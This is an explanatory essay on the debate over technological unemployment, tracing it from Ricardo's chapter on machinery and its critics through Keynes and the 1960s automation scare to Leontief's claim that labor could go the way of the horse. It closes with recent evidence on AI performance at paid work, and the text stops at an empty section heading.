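# Wassily Leontief and the Debate over Technological Unemployment

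## What technological unemployment is, and Ricardo's case that machines can harm workers

Wassily Leontief (1905–1999) was a Russian-American economist who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis, which traces what each industry needs from every other industry, and from labor, to produce its output. He warned that machines would shrink the role of human labor in production as tractors had shrunk the role of horses. The debate over technological unemployment was well over a century old when he joined it. The English economist David Ricardo made the most important early case for the pessimistic side in the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821).

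Technological unemployment is the loss of work that follows when new methods need less labor for the same output. John Maynard Keynes popularized the term in 1930. Labor here is a factor of production, meaning a basic input like land or capital. Economists use the word "compensation" for the processes (lower prices, new investment, new products, lower wages) that supposedly create new work for the people a machine displaces. Anyone who reasons that a 10 percent gain in productivity must destroy 10 percent of jobs ignores compensation. In *The phantom of technological unemployment*, Kapeliushnikov gives the usual name for this mistake, the "lump of labor fallacy," which treats the quantity of output as fixed.

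Discussions of technological unemployment tend to mix up three questions. The first is whether a particular worker loses a job, which happens all the time and nobody disputes. The second is whether the economy's total demand for labor falls, so that displaced workers cannot all find work elsewhere at the old wage. The third is whether labor stays worth employing at all, or whether a machine can do the same work so cheaply that a person can no longer earn a living by it.

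The British cotton industry shows how much the answers can differ. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut that to 300 hours, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Many hand spinners lost their trade, but cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, and handloom weaving took in thousands of people, including former spinners. Then power looms began to mechanize weaving too. Handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and new kinds of work did not become widespread until after about 1850.

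### The compensation argument

Economists who had watched the spinners find new work drew a general rule from their case. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say considered a city where a hydraulic engine replaces the water-carriers. The inhabitants have as much water as before. The carriers earn less, but the mechanics and the people who financed the engine earn more, and if water becomes cheaper, every household has money left over. Bartlett (1984), in *Is Industrial Innovation Destroying Jobs?*, lists what Say thought would limit the harm to the carriers: new machines spread slowly, building them takes much labor, and the carriers themselves gain from lower prices. Say put most weight on the benefit to consumers. In his *Letters to Malthus on Political Economy and Stagnation of Commerce*, he estimated that one pair of millstones did the work of twenty men pounding wheat by hand, whose wages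 near Paris would have been 12,000 francs a year.

The Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch turned this into a complete argument in a March 1821 article, which Ishii (2018) reconstructs in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*. Suppose an invention lets one-tenth of the capital and labor make the same quantity of cotton cloth, and the price falls by nine-tenths. People will then buy far more cloth, so the trade will rehire the workers it seemed no longer to need. Even if people want no more cloth than before, they will spend the money they save on other things, since nobody leaves money idle, and the makers of those things will have to hire. Total spending doesn't fall in either case, so he argued that once workers have had time to change trades, the demand for labor is as great as ever.

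The argument has two premises. The first is that human wants have no limit, except for food and a few other goods. The second, which economists now call Say's law, is that people produce in order to buy, so production as a whole creates the demand for its own output.

Ricardo had believed all of this, and he described his old view fairly before attacking it. On that view, if a machine lets the same number of workers make four times as many stockings, and demand only doubles, some of them must lose their jobs. But the capital that paid them still exists, and its owner wants a return on it, so he will use it to employ them making something else. Ricardo later doubted that last step, because capital that has been turned into a machine still exists but no longer pays wages.

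### Ricardo's £20,000

Ricardo reversed his position abruptly. In 1817 he rejected the economist John Barton's argument that machinery could reduce the demand for labor, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not. In a letter of March 1820 he criticized McCulloch for seeming to doubt this, and Ishii presents McCulloch's 1821 article as partly a response to that letter. About two months after the article came out, Ricardo published the new edition with a chapter, "On Machinery", arguing the opposite. Acemoglu and Johnson think the misery and protests of the handloom weavers probably changed his mind. They may be right, but the evidence is circumstantial. The chapter doesn't mention power looms, and Ricardo attributed the change to an error in his own reasoning.

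Ricardo had assumed that whenever a country's net income rose, its gross income rose too. He used "net income" to mean the rent and profit that landlords and capitalists receive, while gross income also included what supports the workers. He now argued that a machine could raise net income and lower gross income. His example was a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities.

This capitalist owns £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 is circulating capital, which supports the workers through the year. The workers produce food and necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000, or 10 percent on the whole capital. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce food and necessities worth £7,500. After the capitalist consumes the usual £2,000, only £5,500 remains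 to employ labor the following year.

| | Before the machine | While workers build it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital at start of year | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for labor at start of year | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist still has £20,000 earning 10 percent, but the fund for labor has shrunk by 58 percent. Before the machine, the business had to produce £13,000 of goods a year to replace what its workers consumed. Afterwards it has to replace only £5,500, so an output of £7,500 yields the same profit that once required £15,000. The owner's accounts don't show the workers' lost income because they record wages only as a cost.

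The effect on workers depends on how long the machine lasts. McCulloch complained in a letter that Ricardo had not specified this, and Ricardo conceded that a machine that wore out in a year would leave the demand for labor unchanged, since the owner would have to replace its full value annually. A machine that lasts ten years needs much less replacement each year.

Ricardo argued that machines benefit people as buyers, since cheaper goods leave them with more money, but may reduce the number of buyers. In the chapter he imagined a clothier who installs machinery and makes less cloth. The drop in output need not leave unmet demand that would prompt more production, because much of the demand came from farmers who traded food for cloth to feed the clothier's workers. With fewer workers to feed, the clothier buys less food, and the farmers have less to offer for cloth.

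McCulloch at first took this as a concession to Thomas Malthus and the Swiss economist Sismondi, who feared a general glut, in which there are more goods than people will buy. He withdrew the charge when Ricardo pointed out that he was worried about there being too few goods.

McCulloch's better objection was to the example itself. He argued that nobody would invest a fortune in a machine, and risk a change in fashion, to earn the same £2,000. Ricardo replied in a letter of 18 June 1821 with an example in which the machine raises profit. A manufacturer makes 10,000 yards of cloth at £2 a yard, pays out 9,000 of them for labor and keeps 1,000, worth £2,000. With a machine and the same capital, he makes only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500. The price has fallen to £1 10s. a yard, but his profit has risen to £2,250. Output has fallen by more than two thirds even though cloth is cheaper, which refutes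 the claim that a cheaper product must mean a larger output.

Real machines may not behave like this. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), replied with figures showing that British home consumption of cotton cloth had risen from an average of 227 million yards a year in 1816–1820 to 400 million in 1824–1828. This is strong evidence, at least for cotton, against the idea that machinery frequently reduces output. It is less reassuring about workers, since handloom weavers in the same trade had lost half their pay. Freni and Salvadori, in *Ricardo on Machinery*, find that the original example is logically sound if the machine either makes a good that the rest of the economy does not need as an input or improves farming without changing the methods on the poorest land in use.

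Ricardo claimed only that machines could harm workers, and he qualified the claim heavily. He explained that he had imagined a sudden invention for clarity, whereas real inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings rather than capital already in use. He also argued that cheaper goods let capitalists save more from the same profit, and that these savings would soon create a larger fund than the one the machine had consumed. He still expected the demand for labor to grow more slowly than capital, because rising food prices push up wages and higher wages make machines more attractive. He saw no case for discouraging machinery, since a country that tried would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of that country's workers.

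Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, nonetheless describes the harm to workers in Ricardo's theory as permanent. This reading fits Ricardo's numerical example, in which nobody saves anything, but the passage on new savings makes it hard to accept for the whole chapter.

### Wicksell's reply and Samuelson's defense

The example also leaves out changes in wages. Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist writing a century later, thought this was Ricardo's mistake. He argued that displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which lowers wages. Cheaper labor makes the older, labor-intensive methods profitable again, so some employers return to them or never leave them, and the displaced workers find jobs. With everyone employed and a better technique available, total output cannot be lower than before. Wicksell sent a paper on this to the *Economic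 Journal* in 1924, but Keynes, its editor, rejected it. It remained unpublished until Jonung (1981) presented it in the same journal, in *Introduction to "Ricardo on Machinery and the present Unemployment"*.

Ricardo had once used the core of this reply himself. Ishii reports that in a March 1820 letter to McCulloch, Ricardo argued that if one employer's steam engine pushed wages down, the next employer would have no reason to buy one.

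In Wicksell's argument, employment recovers but at a lower wage, as he acknowledged. Humphrey notes that innovation in Wicksell's scheme benefits everyone only if some form of profit-sharing is added. The argument also sets no lower limit on the wage, so full employment could mean that workers earn less than they need to live on.

Paul Samuelson, who had been Leontief's student at Harvard, defended Ricardo in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988). Ricardo assumed, as most economists of his day did, that population adjusts until wages equal subsistence. Samuelson kept this assumption, let all markets clear, and showed, with examples including one that used robots, that an invention can then raise rent and interest while total wages fall by more, so that gross product declines.

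An invented example shows how Wicksell and Samuelson can both be right. Suppose 100 workers each earn a subsistence wage of 1 and owners receive 20, for a total of 120. Owners then introduce a machine, and the wage falls to 0.8 while everyone stays employed. Workers now receive 80 and owners 46, so the total rises to 126, as Wicksell said it must. But workers cannot live on 0.8, so the workforce shrinks until the wage returns to 1, which in this example happens at 60 workers. Workers then receive 60 and owners 30. Net income, the owners' share, has risen from 20 to 30 since the start, while gross income has fallen from 120 to 90, which is Ricardo's result.

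*Professor Samuelson on Sraffa and the classical economists* calls Samuelson's interpretation of the chapter highly questionable, arguing that the classical economists accepted unemployment as a normal state of a competitive economy and did not need markets to clear. The defense also relies on the working population shrinking through want to explain the fall in output, a mechanism that belongs to 1821 more than to any modern economy. Without it, Wicksell is right about output. Both sides agree that wages fall.

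### Horses, and machines that do all the work

Near the end of the chapter, Ricardo added a case in which workers lose even though output grows. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he could get a larger crop by feeding horses with the food that now supports fifty of them, even after allowing for interest on the price of the horses. When he makes the switch, his net revenue rises and his gross revenue may too, but the fifty men are redundant unless the farm's income grows enough to support both them and the horses. If it does, they may find work in manufacturing or as servants, but not in agriculture. Senior's cotton statistics do not refute this case, because the horses eat what the men used to eat, however large the harvest. Leontief later compared human workers to the horses.

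Ricardo went furthest in his private letters. On 21 June 1821 McCulloch tried one last time to refute him, using the example of a cotton manufacturer who replaces workers producing 100,000 yards with an everlasting machine producing 10,000. McCulloch argued that so small an output would raise the price of cotton, which machines never do. Ricardo replied on 30 June that the price might rise a little for a time, but that the country would still be producing less, and that this could only be because fewer people were at work. If machinery could do all the work that labor did, he wrote, "there would be no demand for labor", a sentence that Acemoglu and Johnson quote. Only capitalists, meaning people who could buy or hire a machine, would have any claim to consume.

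In the published chapter, Ricardo had ruled this out by assuming that people would always have to build and tend the machines. He also did not think that such machines had to do harm. Twelve days earlier, he had told McCulloch that no class would suffer if God handed out finished steam engines that worked without human help. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless the difference lies in who owns the engines and what they cost. Free engines would take nothing from the fund that pays wages. If people had to buy or hire them, the engines would be of no use to someone whose only asset was labor that nobody wanted.

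In an 1821 letter, Ricardo raised the idea that machines might eliminate demand for human labor, well before Leontief did. He presented it as a hypothetical and gave no sign of expecting it to happen.

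## Passing adjustment or lasting surplus of labor: Keynes and the automation scare of the 1960s

An unemployment rate doesn't show whether the unemployment will pass. If displaced workers are between trades, they will find work once they have moved or retrained. If firms are selling too little, they will hire again when spending recovers. But if machines can do people's work for less than a living wage, those people become a lasting surplus of labor. Keynes thought the technological unemployment of his day would pass. In the early 1960s some American writers thought theirs would last, but most leading economists disagreed.

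### Keynes's forecasts

Keynes first wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as a lecture for a boys' school in 1928, as Kaushik Basu recounts in Project Syndicate, and published it in 1930, during the slump. He attributed technological unemployment to people discovering ways to save labor faster than they found new uses for it. Output per head in American factories had risen 40 percent between 1919 and 1925. He thought that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then required.

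Keynes called the resulting unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment," but gave little direct argument that it was temporary, beyond remarking that the changes had come too fast and that the banking system had kept interest rates too high. The rest of the essay suggests that he did not expect new uses for labor to keep up with the labor saved. He expected many human wants, which McCulloch had thought almost limitless, to run out, and people to take the gain as leisure.

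Keynes divided needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbors have, and he thought rich countries might soon satisfy these. People feel relative needs for things that make them feel superior to others, and he conceded that these needs may be insatiable. His conclusion depends on most people caring more about the absolute kind.

Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, assuming no important wars and no important growth in population. That requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He also suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work among people who would be unhappy without any. People usually read the fifteen-hour week as a forecast for 2030, though he gave no date for it.

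Keynes wrote about average income and never explained how people whose labor was less needed would receive their share of it. If someone goes from working 45 hours a week to 15, hourly pay must triple to keep the weekly wage the same, and it must rise 24-fold to make that person eight times better off. Either an hour of labor must become far more valuable or the worker must have some other income. Average income could also rise in the way Ricardo feared, with owners gaining more than workers lose.

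The forecast about living standards has held up well. Output per person has already risen more than fourfold in Britain and more than fivefold in the United States since 1930, despite a world war and a large rise in population. The fifteen-hour week, which would come to about 750 hours a year, has not arrived. The average American worker put in 2,440 hours in 1930 and 1,999 in 1964, according to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. A full-time job still takes 35 to 40 hours a week in most rich countries, and Leontief later gave his own explanation of why the decline stopped. People have wanted much more than Keynes supposed, at least at four or five times the income of 1930.

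### The automation scare

Worries about technology have often surfaced when growth was slowing, as Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth observe in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015). This was true in 1930 and again in the United States after the Korean War. Unemployment was about 3 percent when the war ended in 1953. It then rose and fell with the business cycle, but each boom left it higher than the last, and in the early 1960s it briefly reached 7 percent. Meanwhile, factories were installing machines such as the Milwaukee-Matic, a machine tool that ran on punched paper tape. In 1963, *Life* magazine photographed one surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace.

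In 1949, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, predicted "a decade or more of ruin and despair" from automation. This was three years before Leontief's first article on the subject. The quotation comes from a hostile critic, the Chicago economist Yale Brozen, in *Automation* (1966). In a 1965 lecture, which the university has republished as *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, Brozen pointed out that civilian employment had risen from 59 million in 1949 to 63 million in 1955.

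In *Cybernation*, Michael (1962) coined the title word for the combination of automation and computers. He argued against the usual reassurance that service jobs would absorb people who lost factory jobs. The Census Bureau had needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 and only fifty in 1960. The Bell telephone system was handling 50 percent more calls than ten years earlier with 10 percent more staff. Michael thought computers would also take over much of the work of middle managers. He predicted that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking as well as most middle-level employees do.

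He also explained why the damage might stay hidden for years. Firms that automate mostly stop hiring, so few people can trace their unemployment to a machine. He doubted the standard remedies, because retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for, and shorter hours can spread a task among more people only if people still do it. But he acknowledged that the country might have enough public work to employ everyone, and admitted that nobody knew whether it did.

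The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) was more confident. Its members, who included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three simultaneous revolutions, in weapons, human rights and cybernation. They wrote mostly about cybernation, the joining of computers to self-regulating machines, which they believed could produce almost without limit while needing less and less labor. But most people got their right to consume from a job. People who lost their jobs fell back on small benefits and bought little, so firms cut production and laid off more workers. The committee concluded that the government should guarantee every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right," whether or not they worked.

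Its evidence was mixed. Productivity, or output per hour of work, had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, a fast rate but over only three years. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent. The committee reasonably objected that this figure left out people who had given up looking for work, and estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs and lacked them, twice the official count. It also calculated that private industry had created on its own only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962.

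None of this distinguishes a surplus of labor from a shortage of spending. If people without wages buy too little, the government can cut taxes or spend more, and firms will hire. The committee proposed public works, and estimated that each billion dollars a year would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs. Two of its members, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, dissented in a footnote because they expected machines to fill the new conventional jobs. The case for a lasting surplus depends on this premise, which the memorandum did little to establish.

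The economist Robert Heilbroner, who also signed the memorandum, came closer to doing so in 1965. He argued that machines had already transformed farming and manufacturing and were now moving into the sorting, filing and calculating that office workers did. As machines copied more and more tasks, he wrote, human labor was being "gradually rendered redundant," though he added the qualification "at least, as we now think of 'labor'" (quoted in Akst, *Automation Anxiety*, 2013).

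He also argued that demand for marketable goods must have a ceiling, so that even a nation of psychiatrists and artists would eventually run out of customers. This resembles Keynes's view of absolute needs. His two arguments do not depend on each other, because even if wants are endless, people will lack work if machines can satisfy each new want more cheaply than workers can.

### The case that demand was too weak

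Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already dismissed the idea of mass technological unemployment in a 1962 article, which *Technology Review* excerpted as *52 Years Ago* (2014). He accepted that automation could hurt people badly by making a skill built up over a lifetime worthless. He compared this to a sudden capital loss and wanted society to bear part of it through retraining or tax relief. But he thought it "simply a fallacy" that people could be unable to find jobs while they still wanted goods enough to work for them.

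Solow's argument about whether jobs exist is close to Wicksell's and has the same gap. Solow did not say in the article whether people could live on the wage at which everyone would find work.

The sociologist Daniel Bell attacked the evidence for an automation revolution in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. Productivity had grown by about 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and 3 percent since, but much of the acceleration came from farms, where surplus workers had left for better-paid jobs. In manufacturing the postwar rate was only 2.5 percent. A survey of ten federal agencies that used computers heavily found that the machines had displaced 1,628 of 1,325,000 employees in three years, very few of whom had lost their jobs. Bell conceded that the agencies were growing, so they are a poor guide to industries that were not. Leon Keyserling, a liberal economist, agreed in the same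 magazine that automation did not rule out full employment, but thought Bell's long averages understated how fast productivity was now rising.

Bell also drew on lectures that Solow gave in 1964. If machines were making unskilled workers unemployable, unemployment should have become more concentrated in certain regions and occupations. Solow found no such shift, which suggested that the whole economy was short of demand.

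Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964 to settle the matter. Its fourteen members included Solow, Bell, business executives and the union leader Walter Reuther. They started from the premise that unemployment rises when output grows more slowly than productivity and the labor force combined, after allowing for any fall in working hours. For the late 1960s they expected productivity to grow by 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by 1.9 percent, while hours declined by perhaps 0.3 or 0.4 percent. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. From 1953 to 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 percent a year.

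The arithmetic alone cannot show whether slow output growth or fast productivity growth was to blame, since a change in either would have balanced the sum. The commission blamed weak demand because, after the government raised demand with the tax cut of early 1964, unemployment fell most among the people whom automation had supposedly made useless. In 1965 the unemployment rate for workers with eight years of schooling or less dropped from 7.6 to 5.9 percent, while the rate for college graduates fell only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent.

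To explain this, the commission described the labor market as a queue. Employers hire the applicants they like best first, and reach further back when they can sell more. Education and technology affect a person's place in the queue, while total demand determines how many people are hired. The commission summarized its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work." It still recommended public jobs for people at the back of the queue and a minimum income for those who could not work, so its proposals were closer to the Triple Revolution committee's than its diagnosis would suggest.

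Reuther, who led the automobile workers' union, signed the report but complained with four other members that it lacked urgency. They noted that productivity was growing more than 50 percent faster than before the war and that a surge of new workers was coming. But they agreed that the problems of the next decade could be solved economically and that the obstacles were political. Reuther's warning that the government would fail to act was very different from Heilbroner's claim that labor was becoming redundant.

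Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel prize in economics, disputed Heilbroner's argument in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966. Unemployment was below 4 percent after half a century of rapid technical advance, so Simon concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determined the level of employment. He also ridiculed the idea that demand had a ceiling. He expected average family income to reach $28,000 by 2006, in 1966 dollars, and trusted people to find ways to spend it. Akst judges him right about the spending but wrong about the income, since his forecast was equivalent to more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars.

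### What the fall in unemployment refuted

Unemployment was 5.4 percent at the start of 1964 and 5.1 percent when Congress created the commission. By February 1966, when the commission reported, it had fallen to 3.8 percent, as Conversable Economist (2014) notes. It averaged 3.5 percent in 1969.

This refuted the near-term forecasts. The Triple Revolution committee had written that unemployment among black Americans could not be expected to drop substantially and that promises of jobs were "a cruel and dangerous hoax." Within two years employers were hiring the workers it had expected to stay unemployed. The Vietnam War makes this evidence harder to interpret, because military spending added to demand, and the committee had argued that such spending was already hiding the true surplus of labor. But employers with war orders still had to find workers who could do the job. If machines had made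 unskilled workers useless, employers would have filled the extra orders with more machines and hired few additional unskilled workers.

The fall in unemployment is weaker evidence about who benefited. The official rate still left out people who had stopped looking for work, and this omission mattered more later. Akst reports that the proportion of men outside the labor force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent, and that median earnings for men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation between 1969 and 2009. Trade, early retirement and competition from new workers explain some of this, so the figures do not prove the committee right. Still, the unemployment rate could be low while the market for many men's labor was poor.

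A few good years could not refute the long-run claim either. Congress had asked the commission about the next ten years, and its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that it had not tried to deal with the distant future. Simon's evidence covers half a century in which machines left people plenty of tasks to move into. It gives good reason to distrust claims that the tasks have run out, but it cannot establish that they never will.

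Leontief reviewed the commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He praised its practical recommendations but thought it had avoided the most important question, which was how new technology would divide the national income between hired workers and the owners of machines, land and other resources. The commission had instead asked whether total spending could keep up with what a fully employed economy produces.

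## Leontief's claim that labor can become obsolete as a factor of production

Leontief gave a pessimistic answer to the question he thought the commission had avoided. He expected computers to do to mental work what engines had done to physical work. He thought competition among employers, which had raised wages for two centuries, would then start to lower both wages and labor's share of national income. At the extreme, labor would become obsolete, meaning that workers could no longer earn enough from their work to live on. The claim includes no date, so it could be true even if every forecast of when unemployment would rise turned out wrong.

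### The texts, and the date of the horse comparison

Leontief took up the subject in "Machines and Man", an article in a 1952 issue of *Scientific American* about self-regulating machines (Volume 187, Issue 3). In its summary, the magazine asked whether industry could afford such machines and whether they would cause widespread technological unemployment.

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, an article based on his 1979 testimony to Congress, Leontief (1979) returned to the second question. He argued that Americans had long adjusted to labor-saving machines by working fewer hours. As their pay rose, they took part of the gain as free time, which he called voluntary technological unemployment. The average week in manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but the decline then stopped, and the week was still 41.8 hours in 1977. Leontief thought the decline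 would probably have continued if real wages had risen faster. Without further cuts in hours, he expected involuntary technological unemployment, which arises when technology reduces the demand for labor and the supply does not adjust.

The 1979 article already compares workers with horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, date the comparison to 1983, which is at least four years too late. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* dates it to 1966 but cites no text from that year. That date may refer to Leontief's review of the commission's report.

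The comparison became prominent in 1983. That May, *The New Economy*, a Time cover story (Alexander, 1983), quoted Leontief's prediction that human workers "will go the way of the horse." Leontief (1983) gave the fullest version in a chapter of *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, a National Academy of Engineering volume. The blog Fabius Maximus reproduces the chapter. Copies word the sentence about horses differently, but in each Leontief predicts that the role of human labor will shrink in the same way that tractors first reduced and then ended the role of horses in farming.

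### Muscle, mind and instructions

Leontief thought earlier machines had been good for workers because they reduced the need for physical labor but increased the need for mental labor. Engines took over the lifting and hauling, but people had to run them, and more complicated machines took more thought to run. Wages rose as a result. He considered this history a poor guide to computers because they take over the thinking as well. *The Distribution of Work and Income*, his 1982 essay in Scientific American, describes them as machines that assume "the functions of the human nervous system," in a passage reprinted by Conversable Economist.

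In the 1983 chapter Leontief added that a machine can in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions. The economist David Autor has built an influential argument on the work that nobody can reduce to instructions. In 2003 Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in explicit rules. People do many things, such as driving through traffic, without being able to state the rules they follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

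Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, replied that a machine need not follow human rules. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating 200 million moves a second. A later system judged photographs of skin blemishes as accurately as dermatologists by searching for patterns across 129,450 past cases. Neither system required anyone to first spell out how a grandmaster or a doctor makes such judgments. Susskind also pointed out that machines soon performed some of the tasks thought to be safe from automation. A basic driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 article, and an app that identifies birds came out in the same year that Autor named recognizing a bird from a fleeting glimpse as something computers could not readily do.

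These examples remove tacit knowledge as a barrier in principle, but a few striking cases are little evidence of how much paid work machines can do. The Remote Labor Index measures this better by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. Freelance clients rarely give complete instructions, so this result is evidence against the idea that machines can do only work that someone has fully specified. However, the index covers only remote work, and Claude Fable 5.2 still failed on more than half of the projects.

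Leontief made an exception for creative imagination, which he thought was the only human faculty that machines seemed unable to replace. He believed art, science and leadership all depended on it. Two AI results in mathematics now severely test this exception, because people would have credited either one to imagination if a mathematician had produced it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

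Part of the exception still holds. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the purpose of solving them is human understanding. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that models given research tasks reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. So machines can already find original solutions to problems that people set, but they are weaker at judging what is worth pursuing. Even if that weakness lasts, it would not protect many jobs because, as Leontief observed, only a few outstanding people ever win general recognition for their imagination.

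### Oats and wages

Wicksell had argued that displaced workers can always find jobs if wages fall far enough. Leontief agreed that a pay cut could delay workers' replacement by machines, just as a farmer who fed his horses less could have put off buying a tractor. But tractors kept improving, and a horse needs a minimum amount of feed. He expected machines to improve without limit, whereas wages can fall only so far, which Wicksell's argument did not take into account.

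Suppose a machine does one worker's job for $100 a day, that this cost halves repeatedly, and that a worker needs $40 a day to live. No employer will pay the worker more than the machine costs.

| Times the cost has halved | Highest wage for a worker who matches the machine | Highest wage for a worker who does twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $200 |
| 1 | $50 | $100 |
| 2 | $25 | $50 |
| 3 | $12.50 | $25 |

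When the machine's cost first halves, from $100 to $50, a worker who used to earn $80 can keep the job by accepting $50. After the second halving, an employer would pay at most $25, which is less than the $40 the worker needs to live on. If the cost falls smoothly, the wage reaches $40 when the machine has become 60 percent cheaper. Training that doubles the worker's output lets the worker keep earning a living wage through one more halving.

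The example's weak point is that it fixes the cost of living at $40. Machines also make goods cheaper, and if the cost of living fell as fast as the cost of the machine, the worker's wage would never fall below it. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the replacement of horses without preventing it, perhaps because stabling and care did not get cheaper in the same way. For people, housing might similarly stay expensive, since machines cannot make more land.

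Many economists reply that comparative advantage guarantees people something to do. Even if machines are better at every task, their lead is larger in some tasks than in others, so more gets produced when people do the tasks where they lag least. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth rely on this principle when they argue that most workers will still have useful tasks in a much more automated economy. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why the principle did not save the horse. Suppose that in a day a horse can plow one acre or haul five ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plow five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. For each acre plowed, the horse gives up five ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. A farmer who owns both and has three acres to plow should let the horse plow one of them, which frees the tractor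 to haul another ten ton-miles. But if hauling ten ton-miles earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse. Comparative advantage determines the best use of a horse the farmer is keeping anyway, but it does not set a minimum on what the horse's work is worth.

Workers might escape this if machines also made them more productive, as power tools and spreadsheets have done. In a discussion below the essay, its author sketches a model with two ways of producing the same output. In one, people work with equipment. In the other, machines work alone. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so as the machines improve, people get less equipment to work with. Using the traditional assumption that a third of the income from the first method goes to the owners of equipment, the growth rate of wages is:

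wage growth = 1.5 × (growth of technology that helps workers) − 0.5 × (growth of technology that replaces them)

Wages fall unless the technology that helps workers improves at least a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 2 percent a year and the second by 10 percent, wages fall by 2 percent a year. Leontief's conclusion therefore requires the technology that replaces workers to improve much faster than the technology that helps them.

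Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, reached a less bleak result with a model of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the ability of computers to do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, computers take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Each worker's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. Labor's share of income approaches zero because computing power keeps growing faster than the workforce.

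In Restrepo's model, labor becomes as unimportant to production as Leontief feared, yet people might still live on their wages. Unlike the $100 machine, his computers never become nearly free, because computing power always has other valuable uses. A worker could be well paid if a computer would need a great deal of computing power to do the same job. But if better software kept reducing the amount needed, the wage would fall too, and Leontief's argument about oats would apply again. Leontief's phrase about labor losing its importance covers two different outcomes, a vanishing labor share and a wage too low to live on.

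### Why rising productivity can hide the decline

Much of the argument over automation in the 1960s centered on output per hour of work. Leontief thought this figure could be misleading about what labor was worth. His example was a telephone exchange with 1,500 operators that gradually installs automatic switchboards while the number of calls stays the same. If the exchange handles 1.5 million calls a day, each operator at first accounts for 1,000. The figure rises to 10,000 when 150 operators are left and to 1.5 million when one is left, and productivity becomes infinite when that last operator leaves.

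The number of calls per operator rises because calls connected by the switchboards are credited to the operators, not because the operators have become better at their work. Leontief applied the same arithmetic to farms. If the harvest stays constant while tractors replace horses, output per horse rises until the last horse is gone, and output per tractor falls, even as tractors become the better buy. A farmer deciding whether to keep a horse ignores both ratios and compares the total cost of farming with and without it.

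Output per worker and pay have usually risen together, and the example is consistent with that. It shows only that output per worker can rise both when workers are becoming more valuable and when they are being phased out.

### Whether displaced workers find another use

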